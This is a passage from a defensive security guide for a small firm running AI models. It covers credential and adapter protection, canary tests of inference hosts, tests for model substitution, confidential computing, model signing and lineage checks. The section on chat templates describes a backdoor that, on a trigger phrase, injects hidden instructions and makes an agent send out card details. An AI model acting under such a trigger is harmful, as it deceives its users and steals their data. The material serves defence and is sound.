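| Release job | Read the approved adapter; upload it to the host | Read the letters |
| Test server | Read the adapter under test | List or open any other file |
| Backup job | Add new encrypted copies | Read or delete old ones |

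Read-only access is all a thief needs to copy weights and adapters. An engineer can check the access setup in an afternoon by signing in as each identity and trying to open files that identity should not be able to read.

The data an identity can reach matters as much as how narrowly its access is limited. Uber's provider could open only the storage Uber had built for it, which kept the intruder out of Uber's other systems, but that storage held licence data on nearly 150,000 people. If a supplier needs records for one job, the customer can copy in just those records and remove them afterwards.

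Customer-held encryption keys give the firm some control over the copy at the host. The host stores the adapter encrypted and must ask the firm's key service to unlock it before loading it. Someone who steals the host's disks or backups cannot read the adapter. The firm also gets a log of the requests and can refuse new ones, although doing so will eventually stop the product too.

Even with customer-held keys, an intruder using the host's credentials may be able to unlock the file just as the host's software does. Protecting its contents while the model runs requires confidential computing, another SL4 measure. For a firm of 60, customer-held keys are worth having if the host offers them at little cost, but they are a poor reason to choose a host that is weaker in other ways.

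Short-lived credentials are less useful to an intruder who finds them. The session records that Cursor shared with Fireworks were mostly from 2025, so some of the credentials in them may have been valid for ten months or more. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time anyone found it. But an intruder who controls the machine that requests credentials can keep requesting new ones, so a short lifetime helps more against stolen files than against an ongoing break-in.

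Some credentials have to last longer because the host's software doesn't support anything else. The firm can restrict these to the network addresses where it expects them to be used, as Cursor has done more widely since the breach. This might have stopped whoever entered Uber's storage with valid credentials, unless they were working from the provider's own machines. It also makes sense to scan training data for credentials before sharing it, because Cursor's losses spread from the few records in which someone had missed them. An agent's credentials raise further problems, which depend on its tools.

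The firm should also log every read of the adapter. Many cloud services don't record individual file reads unless the customer turns this logging on, often for a fee. Few programs need to open an adapter, so an alert whenever any other program does will produce few false alarms. The alert won't prevent copying, since 84 megabytes can be transferred in seconds on a fast connection, but the firm will know that the file was copied.

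Deletion is the cheapest of these measures, but it has to happen before a breach. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks after the intruder had already been there. Cursor's bucket would have held far less if its files had expired after 90 days.

The claims firm trains on its own machines, so its host doesn't need the 40,000 letters. A company that trains at its host should remove the dataset and checkpoints as soon as it has tested the result. The claims firm can also delete old adapter versions at the host and the copy on the engineer's laptop. It should get the host's maximum backup retention time in writing.

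A customer needs its own copy before it deletes anything. Fireworks temporarily turned off self-service dataset uploads and downloads after the breaches, according to 杨, and a customer whose only copy was there would have had to ask Fireworks for it.

### Copying a model by querying it

These measures protect files, but a competitor can imitate the claims firm's model without access to its files. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many inputs, saves the answers and fine-tunes another model on the pairs. The resulting model contains none of the original's weights but gives similar answers to similar inputs.

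Suppose the original model answers an input *x* with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The copyist's model gives each token a probability *q*, based on the input and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the copyist's model to minimize the sum of −log *q* over all the tokens, which makes it as likely as possible to produce the original's answer.

Some services also return the original model's probabilities for several candidate tokens at each step. The copyist can see from these how close the model came to writing something else, and so learns more from each answer. Claims handlers don't need these probabilities, and the firm's application should never pass them on.

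Distillation was already inexpensive in 2023, when researchers at Stanford University trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They paid less than $500 for the examples and less than $100 for the training. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as the OpenAI model did, but it was too small to match everything the larger model knew. A model's performance on a narrow task is easier to copy, because a modest number of examples can cover most of the inputs.

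Suppose a competitor tries to copy the claims firm's letter-writing model by training on 10,000 letters that the model writes. The number is a guess, and the competitor would find the right one by testing. If each request and its answer total 2,000 tokens, three passes over the set make 60 million tokens. The firm's own training run used the same number, so the computing again costs less than $50. At an assumed price of 50 cents a letter, the queries cost $5,000. The competitor also has to invent 10,000 plausible claims, which a frontier model can do cheaply. By comparison, the firm spent $68,000 on cleaning its letters and making the adapter.

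The competitor would not get the training letters, except for any fragments the model repeats. Distillation therefore threatens the firm's business much more than claimants' privacy.

Developers of frontier models face the same kind of copying, and US government agencies warned about distillation in September 2026. LLMjacking could implicate an integrator in such copying. Queries sent with the claims firm's stolen key would look like the firm's own, and the developer might suspend the firm's account if it took them for distillation.

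Rate limits slow down anyone trying to copy a model by collecting its outputs. Suppose the claims firm serves 12 insurers, each sending about 50 claims a day. If the firm limits each customer to 100 letters a day, collecting 10,000 letters takes 100 days. Someone with ten accounts needs only ten days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on checking who can open an account. Those checks are easier for the claims firm, which signs a contract with every insurer, than for a service that anyone can join with an email address.

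Monitoring can catch careless copyists. Requests that arrive at a steady pace through the night, or that go through every type of claim in order, don't look like a claims department's work. The firm can also check each claim number against the insurer's system before writing a letter, which is a better test than most AI companies have. Invented claims would fail this check, so a copyist would need real ones.

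An insurer that submits 50 real claims a day will collect 10,000 letters in 200 working days just by using the product as intended, and no monitoring could distinguish this from ordinary business. The claims firm can forbid its customers to train a model on the letters, but it might never find out if one did.

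## Check what hosts and resellers do with prompts and which model they run

The claims firm can count the copies of its adapter but not of its system prompt, because it sends the prompt to other companies thousands of times a day. Any of them could keep the prompt, change it, or answer with a cheaper model than the one the firm pays for. The firm can test for some of these problems.

### What each company on the path can read

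A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the application has to resend everything each time. When the claims firm's agent starts on a burst-pipe claim, its request contains the system prompt, descriptions of the nine tools and the handler's question. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured instruction to open a particular claim file. The firm's software opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. If the job takes eight steps, the software sends the system prompt eight times, and the last request also contains the claim file, the invoices and all the earlier tool calls.

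TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects data only as it travels from one company to the next. The reseller has to decrypt each request to see which model it is for, and the host has to decrypt it again to run the model, so every company on the path can read the system prompt, the tool calls and the reply.

Model providers don't normally sign replies, so if a reseller changed the bank account in a payment call, the firm's software could not detect the change. *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) studied 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that inserted malicious code into replies. Eight of those were free services from public forums, which a supplier to insurers would be unlikely to use, but a paid reseller has the same technical ability to alter replies.

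A firm that uses a router may not know which host handles its prompts. OpenRouter, one of the best-known routers, offers more than 600 models across more than 80 hosts and picks a host by price, speed or quality (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Intermediaries may also store the data that passes through them. 302.ai, which resells access to many AI services, exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026).

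Many hosts therefore offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses after answering a request. When a router's customer sets a ZDR flag, the router sends the request only to hosts that have made this promise. Usually no technical measure enforces the promise.

### Nearly two million prompts with planted secrets

Dragos, a US cybersecurity company, tested such promises with canary tokens, which are fake secrets. If anyone uses one, they must have read the text containing it. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results in November. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the study found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

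From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique links and credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Dragos could therefore trace any use of a link or credential to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

The researchers also mapped the routes, as KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes. Each request included the URL of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, and each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, which exposed the chain of systems. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

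Attackers were stealing data at three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The largest was in late October. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one host during a few short windows, and the attacker took every one. Some of the keys were in requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic where it first reached the host.

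The attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos thinks they almost certainly also copied customers' real requests, which passed through the same machines.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had the ZDR flag. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. A host can honour ZDR and still lose a prompt this way, because ZDR only covers what the host stores afterwards, and the attacker copies the prompt as it arrives.

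Sellers on an open marketplace for AI access read customers' prompts without having to break in. They offered models at the lowest prices and switched on request logging. Many seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same person tested an AWS key that Dragos had sent through a different router. That router had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and its operator told Dragos that it has stopped doing so.

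Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened about two-thirds of the links in requests marked for ZDR or no data collection. Prompts sent to US hosts of the same models set off the same scraper. Dragos did not name the laboratory in its post, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos has identified it as MiniMax.

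The results don't show how often prompts leak in general, because Dragos chose which services to test. It could detect only readers who used what they found, so there were probably more readers than it detected. Rašić says the hosts broke their promises but there was no security breach. That description fits the laboratory but not the three hosts with intruders.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

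On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three hosts and taken ZDR status away from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one host's entry point for one model. Some of the 125 lost the status only as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method to run continuously, and an endpoint must pass validation to regain ZDR status.

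OpenRouter did not name the three hosts. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they are apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, based on a social media post. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether these are the three hosts that attackers breached.

MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. It has switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the notice.

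This would explain the automatic visits, but it is a weaker explanation for what happened 24 days after Dragos sent one of its prompts to the laboratory's models. Someone posted the secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the company only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But the person could have found the full link in a security log, and the people in the chat may have been staff looking into Dragos's complaint. Even if so, the company still had part of a customer's prompt more than three weeks later.

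### A canary test for a small firm

An integrator can run the same kind of test with a few hundred prompts. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of a governance framework for AI in finance, describes planting such markers in queries to a hosted model to detect leaks. The claims firm could set this up in a day or two.

An engineer writes 300 invented claims and puts one secret in each. The secret can be a unique link to a web server the firm controls, or an AWS key that belongs to an empty account and has no permissions. The key must have no permissions because Dragos's intruders tried to create new users with the keys they stole. The engineer records the time, model, reseller, host and privacy setting for each secret in a spreadsheet, and creates another 30 secrets but never sends them. If someone uses one of those 30, the leak is inside the firm, or a scanner is guessing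 addresses.

The agent's tools have to be off during the test, because the agent might open a link itself. If the host also sells directly, half the requests should go straight to the host. A leak that occurs only on the reseller's route then points to the reseller or to something it passes requests to.

Running the test for a long time matters more than sending many requests. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the test links Dragos sent to MiniMax were opened 40 to 130 hours later. One large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request. The firm should spread its requests over several weeks, since an intruder may be active for only a few hours, and keep watching for at least three months.

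| What the firm sees | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| A visit to a link within seconds | A company on the path scans links automatically |
| A visit days or weeks later | Someone stored the link or the prompt |
| An attempt to use a key | Someone searched the prompt for secrets |
| Nothing | Nobody used these secrets while the firm was watching |

If someone tries a decoy key, the firm should replace every real credential sent by the same route and stop using that route until the host or reseller explains what happened.

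Silent canaries are only limited evidence that nobody at a host is misusing prompts. Suppose someone at a host uses 1% of the secrets that pass through. The chance that 50 canaries all stay silent is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. With 300 it is 5%, so 300 silent canaries give the firm fairly good grounds to think the rate is below 1%. But canaries detect only the use of secrets, and people can read prompts without using anything in them. A competitor who wants the firm's instructions has no reason to open a link. If a host breaks its promise and stores every prompt, no canary will go off until someone goes through the store. Now that Dragos has published its method, careful thieves will also look for canaries and avoid them.

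The firm doesn't need to run any tests to limit which companies handle its prompts. On OpenRouter, a customer can restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints and can separately refuse hosts that may store data, which the default setting allows. Turning off training in the account settings does less, because it excludes only hosts that train on customers' data. Rašić argues that customers have to specify exactly which hosts they use. They should also turn off automatic fallback, or their requests may go to other hosts during an outage. Buying the frontier model directly from its developer would leave one fewer company able to read the firm's prompts.

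### Testing which model answers

A seller can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised one, meaning one with its weights rounded to fewer bits. At half a byte per weight, the claims firm's open model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4, so it can run on cheaper hardware but may make more mistakes. A seller running the right model can still change its behaviour by adding text to prompts. Dragos found one seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

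A buyer can check which model a seller runs by collecting many replies from the seller and many from a trusted copy of the model, then using a two-sample test to see whether both sets could have come from the same source. This is more reliable than asking the model for its name, because it may repeat whatever its training or a hidden prompt supplied. It is also more reliable than checking a single reply, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

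A common measure for the comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two replies are. If *P* is the distribution of the trusted model's replies and *Q* the distribution of the seller's, then

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent replies from the trusted model, *y* and *y*′ are independent replies from the seller, and E is the average over all such pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The terms cancel to zero if both groups come from the same distribution and, with a suitable kernel, only if they do.

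Suppose the claims firm asks each model four times whether to accept a claim or refer it to a specialist. The trusted copy answers accept, accept, accept, refer. The seller's model answers accept, refer, refer, refer. The kernel is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise.

- **Within the trusted group:** 3 of the 6 pairs match, an average of 0.5.
- **Within the seller's group:** 3 of the 6 pairs match, also 0.5.
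- **Between the groups:** 6 of the 16 pairs match, or 0.375.

The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. To find out whether that is large, the firm pools the eight answers, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way and recalculates the estimate each time. Of the 70 divisions, 34 give 0.25 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result almost half the time, and eight answers are far too few to tell the models apart. If each model answered 40 times in the same proportions, fewer than one random division in 10,000 would give so large a difference.

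Letters need a different kernel because two long letters are hardly ever identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) used one that counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. With an average of only 10 replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or further fine-tuning, about 77% of the time. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

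The audit showed that an endpoint's name did not reliably indicate what it was running. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because some hosts may have quantised a model openly or misconfigured it. The models and services tested are now out of date.

Unofficial resellers of frontier models have done worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs" used in 187 academic papers. These services claim to pass requests to models such as GPT or Gemini, but have no authorisation from the developer. In tests, their performance differed from the official model's by up to 47%, and nearly 46% of fingerprint tests, which are meant to identify a model from its answers, failed to confirm the advertised one. A reseller that has a contract with the developer has more to lose, so these rates are weak evidence about the claims firm's own supplier.

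### What defeats a substitution test

A dishonest seller can answer a share λ of requests with the cheap model and the rest with the real one. The difference between the seller's average behaviour and the real model's is then λ times what it would be under full substitution, and MMD², which squares that difference, is λ² times its full value. If the seller substitutes one request in ten, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the firm needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect the substitution.

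*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods against sellers who mixed models, quantised them or recognised test questions. Methods that used only the text of replies were weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to each token was more reliable, but many services don't provide those probabilities.

A seller who recognises test prompts can send only those to the real model. The claims firm should use realistic invented claims as its test prompts, send them with its production key and spread them through the working day. Getting ten replies to each of 25 prompts would cost less than a dollar on the small model.

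For the open model, the firm can run its own copy with the adapter on a rented machine and compare its replies with the host's. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, so the firm should first compare two of its own copies to see how much variation is normal. For the frontier model, the firm can buy reference replies directly from the developer on the same day as the test, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

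A test like this can catch a host that has swapped or quantised the whole model. It is poorly suited to catching an attacker who alters 1% of letters, because the firm would need about 10,000 times as many replies. A backdoor that responds only to a certain garage's name could go undetected if no test prompt mentioned the garage. The weekly test for an altered adapter therefore has to focus on cases an attacker would profit from, such as large claims and frequent payees.

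### How confidential computing works

Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that prompts normally sit unencrypted in the server's memory while a model processes them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), with a key that never leaves the chip, so the host's administrators and other software on the server see only scrambled data. Recent NVIDIA chips can extend this protection to the graphics processor that runs the model.

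The customer still needs evidence that the machine at the other end really is protected. Remote attestation provides it as follows:

1. The host starts the protected machine, and the chip computes hashes of the software it loads.
2. Software inside the machine creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one there.
3. The customer's application sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old answer.
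4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and the public key. The customer can trace the signature to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.
5. The application checks the signature, confirms that debugging is off and compares the hashes with those of software that auditors have read.
6. If everything matches, the application encrypts the prompt with the public key. A reseller can pass it on but can't read it.

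The report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. If the hashes also cover the weights, it shows which model the software loaded. This is much stronger evidence of the model's identity than any test of replies. The customer can then check a ZDR promise by reading the code. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that has offered this protection since September 2026, plans to publish its whole serving software so outside auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data.

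Attestation can be sound even when the attested program has a security flaw, as happened at NEAR AI, a host that sells private inference. NEAR AI ran the open-source program SGLang inside its TEEs. One of SGLang's control functions can run code that it receives, and is supposed to require an administrator's password. According to Miller, NEAR AI never set one, and an attacker reached the function through a second flaw. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, "including requests running in confidential mode".

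At Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An application that sends nothing until the attestation passes would protect a customer from this mistake, provided it checks for bypass modes.

The reply needs the same protection as the prompt. Venice, a reseller of private inference, used a request format that left the key for encrypting the reply outside the encrypted part. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have substituted their own key and read the replies. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had missed this flaw.

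A firm of 60 has little chance of finding such flaws itself, and it can't yet rely on many others to find them. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice use for this. It dates from 2025 and covered only a shared component. Volunteers noticed the missing password at NEAR AI as early as August but overlooked the other steps of the attack.

### The cost of confidential computing and its physical weaknesses

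The slowdown is small. In 2024, Phala's researchers measured it on NVIDIA's H100 chips at below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for large models and long texts. Phala sells the service, so it has an interest in a low figure, but the result is plausible because the chip computes at its usual speed and the delay comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the graphics processor. For the claims firm, the larger drawbacks are a narrower choice of hosts and models and the engineering time needed to check attestations and keep the list of approved hashes current.

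Someone with physical access to the server can also attack its hardware. TEE.fail, an attack from 2025, uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Researchers built one for less than $1,000 and used it to extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports on Intel machines. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected computer appear protected. DDRop, an attack from 2026, combines an interposer with control of the server. It feeds the processor old encrypted data in place of new, and works against Intel's and AMD's protected machines, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

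Confidential computing therefore helps most against remote intruders and curious administrators. It gives weaker protection against a dishonest host, which can physically open the machines. As far as anyone has reported, the intruders at the three hosts in Dragos's study worked remotely, so the claims firm would benefit from a confidential host that keeps its protection switched on. The firm's frontier model may be harder to protect this way, since Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was only testing private inference.

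The firm could also run the open model on its own premises. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Its memory can supply about 273 gigabytes a second, and the model has to read all 16 gigabytes of its weights for each token, so it can write about 17 tokens a second. A 500-token letter would take half a minute, and the day's 600 letters would take about five hours, even one at a time. No outside host or reseller would see the prompts. But the firm would be hosting the model itself on a single machine with no full-time security staff, and Dragos advises most teams to self-host only their most sensitive work.

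## Check where a model came from before running it

Every model arrives as a set of files from somewhere else. The claims firm downloaded its open model from Hugging Face, may buy its next adapter from a contractor, and fetches its current adapter from its own cloud storage. For each of these, it should find out, in this order, whether the files can run code, whether they are the files their maker released, which model they descend from, and whether training has planted a hidden trigger. The code check comes first because a file that contains code can do damage as soon as an engineer loads it to run the other checks. The later checks also take more work and give less conclusive results.

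### Files that run code when they load

Python, the language of most AI software, can save objects in a standard format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can tell Python to call any function the file's author chose. As Hadad (2026) explains in *Pickle in the Middle*, that code runs as soon as a program loads the file, before the program can validate anything. A poisoned model can therefore copy the machine's credentials before anyone sends it a prompt. Files ending in .pkl, .joblib, .pt or .bin are often pickles. Newer versions of PyTorch, the most common software for loading them, block dangerous calls by default, but a flaw disclosed in 2025 let a crafted file bypass that block in older versions.

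The safetensors format avoids the problem. A safetensors file starts with a short header that gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. The claims firm can refuse weights and adapters in any other format. If it must use a model that exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

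A model with safe weights may still come with unsafe code. Some repositories include Python scripts that the model needs in order to run, and Hugging Face's software will execute them if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. Someone at the firm should read the scripts before anyone turns on that option, or the firm should choose a model that doesn't need them.

### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous stream of text, so a chat template marks where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. The template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that the serving software runs on every request. In GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, the template is in the same file as the weights.

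Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned this program into a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines, without changing the model's weights. The new lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it is there, insert a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise the template produces the same text as before.

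The experiment covered 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each condition. The phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary acceptance test would have passed every model. A similar template made models include an attacker's web address in their answers about 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, and 81% of the time when it was in a hidden comment.

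A poisoned model can do more damage when it runs an agent. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned model triggered by the appearance of a checkout form. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In two larger benchmarks, defences against malicious text in documents or tool results did little to stop template attacks. Only one clearly helped, and it left the agent unable to do its ordinary tasks.

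Hugging Face's security scans didn't flag the poisoned files because they look for malware and unsafe code, and this template contained neither. An earlier flaw, from 2024, let templates in one popular program run code on the machine. The fix limits what a template can execute, but not what text it can insert. Fogel and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

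This gap is wide because the original developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantised files. By April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct templates among them. The practical check is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, since many companies customise their templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. But the claims firm has only one open model, so a person can read the list of differences in a few minutes.

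The firm can also avoid the volunteers by downloading the developer's original weights and quantising them itself with free tools. If a host runs the model, the firm should ask which template the host uses and where it came from.

### How model signing works

A file without code may still be the wrong file. Model signing is a stronger check than the hashes in the firm's inventory, because an attacker who can replace a recorded hash still can't produce the maker's signature without the maker's key or account. A typical procedure has five steps:

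1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the chat template.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. The certificate ties a one-time key to that identity.
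4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. A publisher who watches the log will notice if someone else signs in its name.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

The last step, checking who signed the model, is easy to get wrong. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the recipient to enter the signer's expected identity and the provider that vouches for that identity. A criminal can use their own account to put a valid signature on a poisoned model, so a signature from an unknown signer doesn't show that the model is safe. The firm has to get the right identity from the developer's website or a contract, not from the download page.

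According to Google (2025), signing lets users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. A valid signature shows who released a file, but not that the model behaves well. If someone poisoned the training data before release, the developer will sign the backdoored model in good faith and every recipient's check will pass.

The firm should sign its own adapter too. The software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also accepts ordinary key pairs, which suits a company that doesn't want its employees' email addresses in a public log. The firm should keep the private key in a key management service and let the release job use it only after a person has approved the test results. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks a job that can both change and sign the adapter could produce an altered adapter with a valid signature.

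### Who signs models in 2026

The standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenSSF released the first stable signing software in April 2025 and the specification behind it afterwards. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NGC and Google's model hub Kaggle had both integrated the specification by July 2025. A guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, describes maturity levels for companies that want to adopt signing.

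Adoption is low elsewhere. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files pass from one publisher to the next without signatures or any record of who built them. The claims firm's open model probably arrived unsigned, in which case the firm can't verify the developer's release after the fact. But it can download the files again from the developer's own account, compare their hashes with those of the copy in use, and then sign that copy itself so that it can at least detect any later change.

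### A storage name that anyone could claim

Checking a model file only when it arrives isn't enough. Hadad, of Unit 42, found a flaw in Google's software kit for Vertex AI that let an outsider swap a customer's model during an upload. The kit first copied the model to a storage bucket. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the kit built the bucket's name from the customer's project name and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, but the kit checked only whether a bucket with that name existed, not who owned it.

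An attacker who knew the project name could therefore create the bucket first, in their own account, and open it to every Google Cloud user. The customer's next upload went into that bucket. The attacker's program reacted to the new file in about 0.8 seconds and replaced it with a poisoned pickle before Google's service read it, about 2.5 seconds after the upload. When the customer deployed the model, the pickle ran and could send out the credentials of the machine serving it. The attacker also got a copy of the real model.

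The attack needed no access to the customer's account, and the customer's only mistake was accepting the default. It worked only if the default bucket didn't exist yet, which would include a firm using Vertex AI in a region for the first time. Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0 of the kit, in April 2026.

If the serving software had accepted only safetensors files, the code would not have run, but the attacker could still have substituted a model with altered weights. A signature check before the upload would have passed because the file was still genuine then, so the check has to happen on the machine that loads the model. Where a host controls that machine, the firm should ask the host to verify signatures there. If the host can't, an attestation that covers the weights' hashes gives similar evidence.

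### Abandoned account names

Model hubs have had a similar problem with account names. Programs usually refer to a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Any program that still uses the old reference will then download the replacement.

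Unit 42 demonstrated this in 2025 by registering the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. Its researchers found that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still offered models under some of those names. When they deployed their own replacement model through the catalogues, they gained access to the machine running it. A transferred model carries the same risk, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name only until somebody registers that name.

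The claims firm can protect itself by pinning, which means setting its software to fetch one exact version, identified by a hash, instead of whatever is currently at the address. A new owner of the name can't reproduce that version, so the download fails and the engineers find out. Keeping a copy in the firm's own storage is better still, because the firm then downloads the model only once. Old installation scripts and tutorials are also worth searching, because they tend to contain forgotten, unpinned names.

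### Claims about a model's parent

A contractor might tell the firm that an adapter or model comes from one open model when it comes from another that has a stricter licence or known faults. An AI bill of materials records the claim but doesn't test it. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) audited a set of models on Hugging Face and found several whose stated parent models may be wrong.

A simple test for an adapter is to check the stated parent's hash, load the adapter on that parent, and compare the letters it produces with the contractor's samples. An adapter made for an unrelated model usually won't fit the parent's weight tables or will produce nonsense. It may work tolerably on a close relative of its real parent, so the test can only narrow the parent down to a family of models.

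Checking where a full model came from requires comparing weights, and a crude comparison can lead to a false accusation. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, publicly claimed that a government-backed model from Upstage, another Korean company, was derived from a Chinese one, citing a 96.8% similarity between certain weights. Upstage opened its training records at a livestreamed meeting the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after that, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Digital Today reports that Upstage said the weights in question made up about 0.0004% of the model and look alike in most language models.

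The measure was cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and calculates how closely their directions match. These weights are nearly all positive, so the arrows always point in roughly the same direction. For example, the list 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 rises and the list 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 falls, yet their cosine similarity is 1.06 / 1.10, or 0.96. Subtracting each list's average first gives −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, 0, −0.1, which have a similarity of −1.

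Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* corrected the company's earlier analysis. After the correction, the similarity between Solar and GLM dropped to about 0.01, roughly the same as either model's similarity to an unrelated Microsoft model. A known descendant of GLM still scored about 1.0. Running those two comparisons before publishing would have taken little extra effort and prevented the accusation that Solar was derived from GLM.

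### Lineage tests on weights

Better tests use the order of a model's hidden units. In the claims firm's open model, the feed-forward part of each layer has 14,336 hidden units, one for each column of its large tables. If an engineer reorders the units and rearranges the tables to match, the model gives the same answers. The order depends largely on the random numbers training started from, and fine-tuning doesn't change it.

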